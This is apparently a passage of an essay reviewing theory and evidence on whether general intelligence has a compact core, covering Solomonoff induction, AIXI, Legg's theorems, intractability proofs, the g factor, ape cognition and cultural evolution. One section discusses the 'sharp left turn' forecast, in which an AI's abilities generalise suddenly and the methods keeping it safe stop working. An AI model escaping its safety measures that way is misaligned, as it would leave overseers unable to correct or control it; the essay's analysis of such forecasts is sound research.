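Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. This holds only if the tasks have little in common. Someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in both accounting and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and can do harm when they compete for capacity in the same network. Mathematics can't establish which of these is more common among real tasks. Goldblum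 and colleagues note that many jobs that once had their own specialised programs are now done with the same few network designs, which suggests that real tasks share a good deal of structure.

### A general method for anyone with unlimited computation

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to predict the next symbol. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program and gives each one a starting weight:

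weight = 2^(−program length in bits)

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data, and the probability it gives each possible next symbol is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict it. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One has 10 bits and predicts 0, and the other has 12 bits and predicts 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 80%. If the next symbol is 1, the method discards the shorter program and bases every later prediction on the longer one.

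Solomonoff's programs use a format that keeps their total weight from exceeding 1. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data, and the method always predicts the symbol backed by more weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^(−1000), so the method can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data go on.

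Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with an ideal agent called AIXI. Its surroundings are an unknown program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives every plan a score, using the programs that fit its experience so far:

score = sum over programs of (2^(−program length) × total reward from the plan if that program is the world)

AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest score, observes the result and recalculates. Suppose two programs fit the observations so far, and one is shorter by exactly one bit, which gives it twice the weight. A plan that earns 4 in the more likely world and nothing in the other scores 2 × 4 = 8. A plan that earns 1 in the more likely world and 10 in the other scores 2 × 1 + 10 = 12, so AIXI chooses it.

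Yudkowsky's recipe for choosing actions doesn't specify where its predictions come from. AIXI derives them from experience and the weighting formula, and its full definition fits on a page. AIXI is the best mathematical support for the idea that one compact method could be general.

Nobody can run this calculation, because it covers infinitely many programs and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce its next symbol. It also still depends on an assumption about the world, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most some fixed amount, but a change of 1,000 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^1000. Wolpert replies to people who use this kind of mathematics against the no-free-lunch theorem that they have merely assumed one particular distribution of problems. That seems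 correct, but it barely weakens the core theory as long as the assumption can be stated briefly and is roughly true.

### Legg's limit on methods that computers can run

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no method a computer can run is both as short and as general as Solomonoff's. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually to count as having learned a sequence.

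For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every step. The first symbol is the opposite of p's first prediction, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. If p starts with 0 and afterwards always repeats the last symbol, the sequence is 101010…, which a small child could continue. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

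Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn its opponent's sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. Since the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p, it follows that

complexity of p > n − c

where c is a fixed constant. A predictor that can handle all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Predictors that make random guesses don't escape, because the opponent can choose whichever symbol p thinks less likely.

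This result is less damaging to the idea of a compact core than it sounds, because Legg also showed that a predictor need be only slightly longer than n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If running time doesn't matter, a program of about one megabyte could learn every sequence that any program of nearly that size can generate. Such a program would be compact for software, though more complex than an elegant theory.

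Another of Legg's results narrows the limit further. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate using at most 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, then takes its prediction from the first program, in a fixed order, that has matched the data so far. A sequence requires a long predictor only if it takes so long to compute that nobody could generate much of it.

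The short predictor is general but far too slow to use. With 100 symbols of data, it may need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. An opponent can again defeat a fast predictor, because generating a sequence that contradicts its guesses takes hardly longer than computing the guesses. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count running time. So any predictor that is both short and fast will fail to learn some pattern that a short, fast program can generate.

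This may not matter much outside mathematics. To make the pattern that the predictor misses, somebody has to run the predictor and do the opposite. An enemy with a copy of someone's mind could do that, for example by always hiding a coin in the hand that the person won't choose, but there's no reason to expect it of rivers and chemicals. A core could be simple, practical and good at almost everything in nature, even if its owner could lose to an opponent who had a copy of it.

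### A proof that learning can't get there?

All of this concerns whether a general method exists and how long it has to be. Whether anyone can find it is a separate question. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data can't produce human-like AI in any realistic amount of time. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until somebody tests it rigorously.

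Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Ingenia can collect as many perfect, error-free examples of human behaviour as time allows, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. A program that behaves in a human-like way definitely exists and fits in Ingenia's computer. Ingenia doesn't even have to find a good imitation. It's enough to find, with some modest probability, a program A that does modestly better than chance:

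P(A's behaviour is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + a small margin

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, choosing at random produces a human-like behaviour 1% of the time, and the program must beat 1% by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to one that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows impractically fast as the problem gets bigger. In Hirahara's problem, someone receives examples labeled 0 or 1 and must decide which of two cases is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to hold. If Ingenia had a fast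 learning method, one could solve this problem by running the method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would be. Since nobody can solve Hirahara's problem quickly, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no such method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a gap in this argument. Ingenia's examples are first said to come from human behaviour, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore proved that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, but not that every such method fails on human behaviour.

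Guerzhoy points out that "human behaviour" could be replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, without changing any of the mathematics. The proof would then show that no network can learn to classify those photographs, though one did in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia advantages meant to make the task easier than the real one, so that the real one would be at least as hard. But they also demanded a method that works on every source, which may have made the task much harder than the real one.

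Similarly, many problems that are intractable in general can be solved for the cases that occur in practice. One example is predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the chains found in living things are a small and regular subset of all possible chains, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded by learning that subset. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that planning is intractable in the worst case but still possible in practice.

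To repair the proof, someone would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and show that no learner's built-in assumptions suit it. Some human behaviour may really be unlearnable, since people with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, including ciphers whose output looks like noise. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the person's working, or a computer program for the same cipher, and either could make the task easy. Anyone who removes those from the data and also hides the key has deliberately made the problem impossible. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof.

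### The proof and the fact that humans exist

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result covers any means of producing the AI, so it should also apply to a rerun of evolution. But evolution did produce people. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that anyone who thinks both that humans are physical systems and that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable must accept one of two conclusions. Either P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps explained by an observation selection effect. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. A simpler response is to drop the assumption that the task is intractable.

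Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that Ingenia has to match human behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution didn't have to match anything. Evolution kept organisms that reproduced, and human behaviour is how some of them turned out to behave. But this defence gives up most of what makes the theorem interesting. If evolution didn't need to copy human behaviour to produce general intelligence, engineers don't need to either. A machine that discovered new physics in a thoroughly inhuman way would fail Ingenia's test and still be generally intelligent.

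A better defence is that intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Evolution produced one kind of brain of one size, and even exponential growth can leave the search feasible at one size for a process with a whole planet and billions of years. This is consistent with what we know about human origins. But it means the proof no longer shows that machine search is impossible, because that now depends on how much searching evolution did and whether computers can match it.

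Children test the theorem more directly than evolution does, because each child learns human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples. Each does so with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Children therefore show that a learner with the right built-in assumptions can learn human behaviour, as Guerzhoy suspected might be possible, but they can't show how hard those assumptions are to find.

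Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further than van Rooij and colleagues and call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical or computer model can capture, and that nobody will ever build models that can cope with open-ended surroundings. But people run businesses and raise children with very poor models of the economy and of other people, so general intelligence doesn't require an accurate model of every complex system one deals with. The human example doesn't refute the impossibility claim directly, since a brain isn't a computer model of anything.

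### What is left for evidence

The theorems do not settle the compactness claim. A short general method exists if computation is unlimited, but no short, fast method can learn every short, fast pattern. How much a short, fast method could do in a world like ours depends on how much structure dissimilar tasks share. Even if a compact core is possible, evolution may not have produced one.

Whether a search could find a general method is even less settled. A search needs partial solutions that already score well, and no theorem here describes how well a partial version of a general method would score. Mathematicians may not even be able to prove that a search has succeeded. Legg proved that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. Legg concluded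 that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers could build such a predictor and have only its record on actual problems as evidence that they had succeeded.

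## Is human intelligence one thing, and what separates us from chimpanzees?

Even if a short general method is mathematically possible, people may not use one. Psychologists have argued about whether human intelligence is one thing since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject, such as French, tended to do well in others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. On mental tests, too, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at completing visual patterns. Spearman proposed that one general ability, which he called g, lay behind all of these.

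### How psychologists calculate g

A correlation of 0 between two tests means that scores on one are no guide to scores on the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they are a perfect guide. The g factor summarises the positive correlations among many tests. In the simplest version, each person has a level of g, and

score on a test = loading × g + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on g. If all scores are on the same scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

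If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, each test's loading on g must be √0.4, or about 0.63, and g accounts for 0.63² = 40% of the variation in each test. Principal component analysis instead finds the weighted total of the four scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. In this example the weights are equal, and the total captures (1 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4 = 55%. This figure is higher because the total also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

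*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* analysed four tests taken by more than 15,000 people in a large British health study. The correlations between tests ranged from about 0.30 to 0.41. The first component captured 55% of the variation, and the general factor, g, captured 40%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual range for g as 40% to 60%. The choice of tests has little effect on g. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that two different, diverse sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order, but that the cause of the correlations is still unknown.

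### Correlations without a general ability

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate even if nobody has a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. Say there are 100 bonds, which vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 40 of them. Two tests will share about 16 bonds, so they will correlate at 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4, as in the example above. A psychologist would again find a g that accounts for 40% of the variation, although all four tests share only two or three bonds. According to Conway and colleagues, simulations have since confirmed that sampling explains the correlations as well as a general ability does. The theory's main weakness is that Thomson never identified the bonds.

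Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. On this view, abilities begin separately and help each other grow. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* gives the example of vocabulary and visual pattern puzzles, where growth in either skill benefits the other. In a simplified version, the two skills settle at

vocabulary = V + 0.2 × pattern skill

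pattern skill = P + 0.2 × vocabulary

where V and P are the levels a person would reach if neither skill helped the other. Someone with V = 10 and P = 10 ends up at 12.5 on both. Someone with V = 20 and P = 10 ends up at 22.9 on vocabulary and 14.6 on patterns. Even if V and P are completely unrelated across the population, the final skills correlate at about 0.38.

There is little evidence that such help is strong enough in real children. Ren and colleagues tested 160 schoolchildren in China three times and concluded that the ability to learn associations and the ability to solve new problems strengthen each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the study and found that it doesn't settle whether they do.

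Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory gives Thomson's bonds a psychological meaning. A spatial puzzle needs spatial processes and a verbal puzzle needs verbal ones, but both also need executive attention, the processes that keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. No single process is needed for every question on every test. Within one of these groups, a strong process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one group can't make up for weakness in another:

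chance of solving a puzzle = chance of meeting its attention demands × chance of meeting its spatial demands

A person who meets the attention demands 60% of the time and the spatial demands 90% of the time solves 54% of puzzles that require both. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 60%. Poor attention therefore limits people's scores on nearly every test, which makes the scores correlate.

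Someone who believes in a single core could accept this theory more easily than its rivals, since it makes a few attention processes important in almost every task. But processes that limit performance need not produce it, just as a narrow kitchen door limits how many meals a restaurant can serve without cooking them. Conway and colleagues also admit that the theory doesn't yet specify which attention processes matter or how they are related.

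### What differences between people can't show

Even a complete account of g would explain only why people differ, not what they have in common. If every car in a race has the same engine, the differences in lap times come from drivers, tyres and fuel, and nobody could discover the engine by analysing the lap times. A core that all healthy people have in the same form would likewise contribute nothing to the correlations between tests.

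Even if g had a single cause, that cause would not have to be a core of general intelligence. One proposal that Conway and colleagues list is that g reflects how well mitochondria supply energy to people's cells. If that were right, g would have one compact cause that contains no method of solving problems. Something like g may not be unique to humans either, since *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a similar pattern in pigeons, which don't develop technology as humans do.

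Differences between people are an unreliable guide even to how one person develops. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reported four studies of Greek-speaking children. In one, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training. Abilities that correlated across the group correlated much less within a single child over time. Demetriou and colleagues still propose a core, a mechanism that searches for information, relates it and draws abstractions from it, but they don't think that g, measured across people, shows how that core develops.

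### One kind of cortex, or many special parts?

Brain anatomy provides more direct evidence about the shared design. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, looks broadly similar under a microscope in the areas that handle sight, sound and planning. Most of it has six layers, with similar kinds of cells connected in similar ways. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that all of the cortex runs the same basic procedure, and that its areas do different jobs because they receive different inputs.

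Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this idea on ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed the brain areas where fibres from the eyes usually end and cut the fibres that carry sound, so the eye fibres grew into the hearing pathway instead. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly.

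In 2000 the laboratory reported that ferrets could see with this rewired cortex. The researchers had rewired only one half of each brain, then trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal half. When a light later reached only the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for lights, though they saw less sharply with that half. Similarly, in people who become blind early in life, the visual cortex is active when they read Braille, and they make more mistakes if a magnetic pulse disrupts it.

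Other evidence suggests that minds contain specialised modules. Some people can no longer recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise objects, and at least one patient had the reverse problem. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind consists largely of mechanisms that each evolved for a particular problem. One of their main examples is a puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. About three-quarters do when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be above a certain age, although the puzzle has the same logical form. Cosmides attributed the difference to a mechanism for detecting cheats. Critics answer that the puzzles aren't equivalent, because one rule describes some cards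 and the other tells people how to behave.

A specialised area also need not have evolved for its job. Skilled readers of very different scripts recognise written words with nearly the same small patch of cortex, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old. A general learner could have produced that patch with help from existing connections. Both theories therefore predict an adult brain with many specialised areas. The ferret experiments are better evidence because they show what cortex can learn to do with an input it did not evolve to receive. They don't show that the whole brain works in one way, and the cerebellum, for example, has a quite different structure.

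This evidence supports a general learning mechanism, but it doesn't help explain what chimpanzees lack. Chimpanzees, ferrets and mice all have the same layered cortex. If the core is whatever procedure the cortex runs, evolution found it long before humans existed, and humans have more of it or use it better.

### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. The children should have done better on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but only on the social tasks if humans are mainly better at learning from others. The table gives the share of correct responses.

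| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and judging intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

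The averages match the second prediction closely, but the results varied widely between tasks. One of the four tasks on causes and tools gave each subject a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. On the other three, which involved inferences such as locating a reward from the noise it made, children scored about 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to a core of general intelligence than a special talent for social life would be. About half of the children's lead on social tasks comes from learning by demonstration, which was tested in three trials. Without it, the social averages are 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees.

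Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies like this one compare groups that differ in more than species. The apes lived in sanctuaries, worked from inside cages and were 3 to 21 years old, while the children had grown up in families where people often point at things. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes who had been raised in a human cultural environment did about as well as the children. Cages and age differences should have affected the physical tasks too, so they don't easily explain why the apes matched the children on those tasks. Upbringing is a better explanation, because it could have lowered the apes' scores on the social tasks alone.

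The tasks may also be too crude to detect a difference in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable with those of apes, whose brains are much larger. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported that ravens did about as well as apes. A test on which monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score similarly may measure abilities that most clever animals share. The comparison of toddlers and chimpanzees is therefore decent evidence that toddlers are unusually good at learning from people, but weaker evidence that they are no better than chimpanzees at anything else.

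### More neurons, and not many new genes

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. Her team found an average of about 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion in total and 6 or 7 billion in the cortex. Humans thus have roughly three times as many neurons in a brain roughly three times as large, about what we would expect if an ordinary primate brain were enlarged.

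Primates pack neurons unusually tightly. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger, sparser neurons. But chimpanzees have this advantage too. The counts suggest that no large new organ appeared in human brains, which fits Ngo's view that humans have chimpanzee-like brains with more capacity. The counts can't rule out a change in wiring, since two computer chips with the same number of transistors can do different things.

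Genomes put a tighter limit on the size of the change. In 2005 an international consortium compared human and chimpanzee DNA and found about 35 million single-letter differences, a little over 1% of the letters that could be lined up, plus about 5 million insertions and deletions. About half of these arose in the human lineage. A compressed list of 17.5 million letter changes and their positions would take a little over 20 megabytes, and most of the changes probably do nothing. More complete ape genomes, published in 2025, showed many more differences in repeated and rearranged stretches that the earlier comparison couldn't line up.

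Natural selection also needs time to spread each useful change. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that it can replace about one gene every 300 generations. At 25 years per generation, the six million years since the split from chimpanzees would allow about 800 replacements, including those for walking upright, diet and disease as well as thinking. Later geneticists showed that selection can go considerably faster when it acts on many genes together, so the figure of 800 is a rough guide at best. Six million years was enough time for one new mechanism or several hundred adjustments to evolve, but not for a mind to evolve from scratch.

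Some of the known genetic changes affect brain size. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have working copies of the NOTCH2NL genes, which make the stem cells of the growing cortex multiply for longer before they turn into neurons. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributes the beginning of modern human culture to a single genetic change. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* asks whether such changes caused cultural innovation or resulted from it. Genetic changes can certainly result from cultural innovation. Many adults can digest milk today, for example, because a mutation spread after their ancestors began to keep cattle.

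### The cultural explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that humans succeed mainly because they inherit techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* describes a traditional recipe for arrows from Tierra del Fuego. Each arrow needs two feathers, preferably from upland geese, and a right-handed archer needs feathers from the left wing. Sinew from a guanaco, a relative of the llama, holds them on. The reviewer doubts that anyone reasoned all this out, and can't tell whether some of the steps matter. People could copy the whole recipe without knowing which steps mattered.

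Copying only leads to progress if each generation keeps most of what it inherits. If every generation adds the same amount of knowledge and a fixed share of the total is lost each time, the total levels off at

total knowledge = amount added per generation ÷ share lost per generation

A species that loses half of its knowledge each generation never has more than two generations' worth, while one that loses 1% can accumulate a hundred generations' worth. A species could reduce its losses that much by copying more accurately, without any individual becoming better at solving new problems.

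Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses this explanation to argue against forecasts of a "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope points out that most of what an animal learns dies with it, so almost all the learning in nature was lost until humans began to pass on a useful fraction of theirs.

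Pope estimates that if a brain updates what it has learned twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope concludes that humans became generally intelligent by accumulating better material to learn from, not through a small change to the brain's architecture. In this view, brains had been improving smoothly, but the improvement made little visible difference until people could pass on what they learned.

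Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers use most of their computation to train one large model and keep the result, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them, and keeping only a slight adjustment to the next generation's design. Each new model starts from scratch but uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so even recovering their training perfectly would add little.

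Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, because AIs might speed up AI research or collect new training data for themselves faster than human scientists can. But these reasons are based on how AI works, and Pope thinks that human evolution gives no further reason to expect rapid progress.

### Would AI have thresholds of its own?

Ngo had come to a similar view by 2021. He told Yudkowsky that he used to find the argument that AI would take off because humans had fairly convincing. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because the human takeoff depended partly on a sudden cultural shift that AI training won't include.

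Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages that humans lacked. Nobody can join several brains together or make a brain ten times larger, but engineers can run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computation after training. That reply is now out of date, because companies sell models that do better when they use more computation on a question. Yudkowsky's more general expectation that AI will have its own thresholds may be right, but nobody can predict from the single example of culture where the next threshold is or how large it will be.

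Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, thought that Pope's two routes to rapid progress were a lot like culture. AIs that help to train better AIs are like people who work out how to teach others. If an AI could do the work of a human researcher, and many fast copies of it ran at once, research might speed up by orders of magnitude. Pope agreed that the routes were somewhat like culture but expected a smaller jump, because neither would suddenly allow learning so much faster than everything before it.

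Mowshowitz also objected that Pope was misusing the word "evidence". If civilisation had taken millions of years of steady improvement to reach its present state, he argued, everyone would think a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the sudden jump that humans did make must be at least some evidence for one in AI. Pope replied that it is no evidence, because culture made the human jump practically certain whether or not learning systems have any general tendency to jump.

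They disagree about how likely the human jump was if no such general tendency exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tendency exists, and that it would have made the jump certain. If the jump was also certain without the tendency, as Pope thinks, then the fact that it happened leaves the estimate that the tendency exists at 50%. If culture alone had an 80% chance of producing the jump, the estimate rises to 56%, and if culture alone had only a 20% chance, it rises to 83%.

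### Other animals have culture too

Humans aren't the only animals that learn from each other, which is the best reason to doubt that culture alone made the jump inevitable. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have cultures of some kind. There is also evidence of social learning in birds, whales, reptiles and insects. Researchers still disagree about whether apes copy techniques the way people do. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes deliberately teach, although Kalan and Tennie describe some cases in which an experienced chimpanzee helps a learner at a disadvantage to itself.

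Jan Kulveit made this objection to Pope in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Passing on learning is so useful that evolution had already found many ways of doing it, including imitation, chemical signals and lasting changes to the surroundings, such as beaver dams. Monkeys even have mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Kulveit asks why no other species made so much progress if it was easily available to any species that could transmit its learning.

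By Pope's own arithmetic, even if chimpanzees pass on only one part in a million of what they learn, a hundredth of the share Pope assumed for humans, their culture should advance about 1,000 times faster than their genes, but it plainly doesn't. Cultural progress seems to depend on whether knowledge is gained faster than it is lost, which a count of brain updates doesn't measure. One commenter on Kulveit's post made a similar point, and added that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. The mirror neurons are also weaker evidence than they seem, since monkeys that have them are poor imitators.

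In Kulveit's account, culture still matters, but as a new kind of search. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to vary and compete as genes do, only more quickly, and this second search found things like fire and trade. The trigger might have been very small. In Kulveit's toy example, the first group to repeat the right 128 bits of information gains a magic spell that improves its chances of survival. Animals could have been able to copy well enough for millions of years without ever coming across the right thing to copy. If the human jump happened this way, a similar jump in AI could also be sudden.

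Kulveit also warns against inferring what caused the jump from what humans are like today. Chihuahuas became small and harmless after their ancestors left the wild, so those traits can't explain why their ancestors left. Similarly, human children may be excellent at learning from demonstrations because their ancestors spent thousands of generations in cultures where that skill was useful. The toddlers' score of 86% would then be a result of culture, not evidence of how culture began.

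### What follows for forecasts about AI

The cultural explanation still requires some biological difference. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't develop human-level abilities, so human brains must have something that theirs lack. Ruthenis would call that the core. But a brain that is three times larger, more attentive to other people and able to handle language could be enough to explain the difference, and none of those changes is a new general method of solving problems. Language looks the most like a single invention, but it would be an unusual core, since a person with nobody to talk to would get little out of it.

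If culture explains most of the jump, a fairly small difference between human and chimpanzee brains can lead to a very large difference in what the two species achieve. The contrast between them is then only weak evidence for a new core mechanism. It is also weak evidence that AI will jump suddenly, because the human jump became so large through centuries of accumulated knowledge, and language models get much of that knowledge from the start in their training data. Kulveit's objections still leave the evidence some weight, because nobody knows what set off human culture, and so nobody can rule out a similar change in AI.

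AI might repeat the human experience in one respect, by starting to keep more of what it learns. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that a person could explain something new to GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that the model had not retained it. Pope described a similar loss in animals, whose learning dies with them. Developers can recover some of what is lost by training later models on such conversations. The size of any jump from recovering the rest depends on how much useful learning AI systems do while people use them, which we can't find out by studying fossils or chimpanzees.

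## Does evolution's success show that machines can be made intelligent?

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared building an intelligent machine with building an aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Moravec's conclusion that natural brains should likewise give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put a similar argument into steps:

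1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people will produce human-level AI before long, unless something prevents them.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to get the same result much faster. He saw that someone could reject the second premise by arguing that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck", so he added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both mentions of evolution's success. Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise. The addition makes the argument clearer, but someone still has to show that luck played no great part.

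In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Every route to AI had so far proved harder than expected.

### What humans prove, and what needs more premises

The existence of humans shows only that matter can be generally intelligent. Concluding that machines can be made intelligent requires two more premises. The first is that a search like evolution, on a planet like the young Earth, will usually find general intelligence. The second is that engineers can do at least as well as evolution did.

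Flight supports the premise that engineers can match evolution. In slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman adds fire and nuclear fission, which people produce easily although evolution would struggle to. But evolution has made an enormous number of mice, and no engineer can make one from raw chemicals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from a source other than evolution, and that someone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

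They also consider a version in which computers rerun evolution, which would take less cleverness but a vast amount of computation. Both versions assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to find, and this is harder to support than it looks.

### Nobody evolves where evolution failed

Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, everyone who wonders which is true lives on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be observed only where observers have evolved.

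Shulman illustrates the effect with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could easily have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves. If one theory gives sonar to 90% of planets and another gives it to 1%, finding it here multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by 90. But people could not have evolved on a planet without intelligence, so finding intelligence here may not favour a theory that it evolves often over a theory that it evolves rarely.

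Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how often intelligence evolves. Under Easy, it evolves on half of all suitable planets, and under Rare, on one in ten billion. Someone starts out believing that the two hypotheses are equally likely and that the universe contains 10²⁰ suitable planets, enough that intelligent beings will exist somewhere under either one. What should this person conclude from the fact that humans exist? Philosophers give two main answers.

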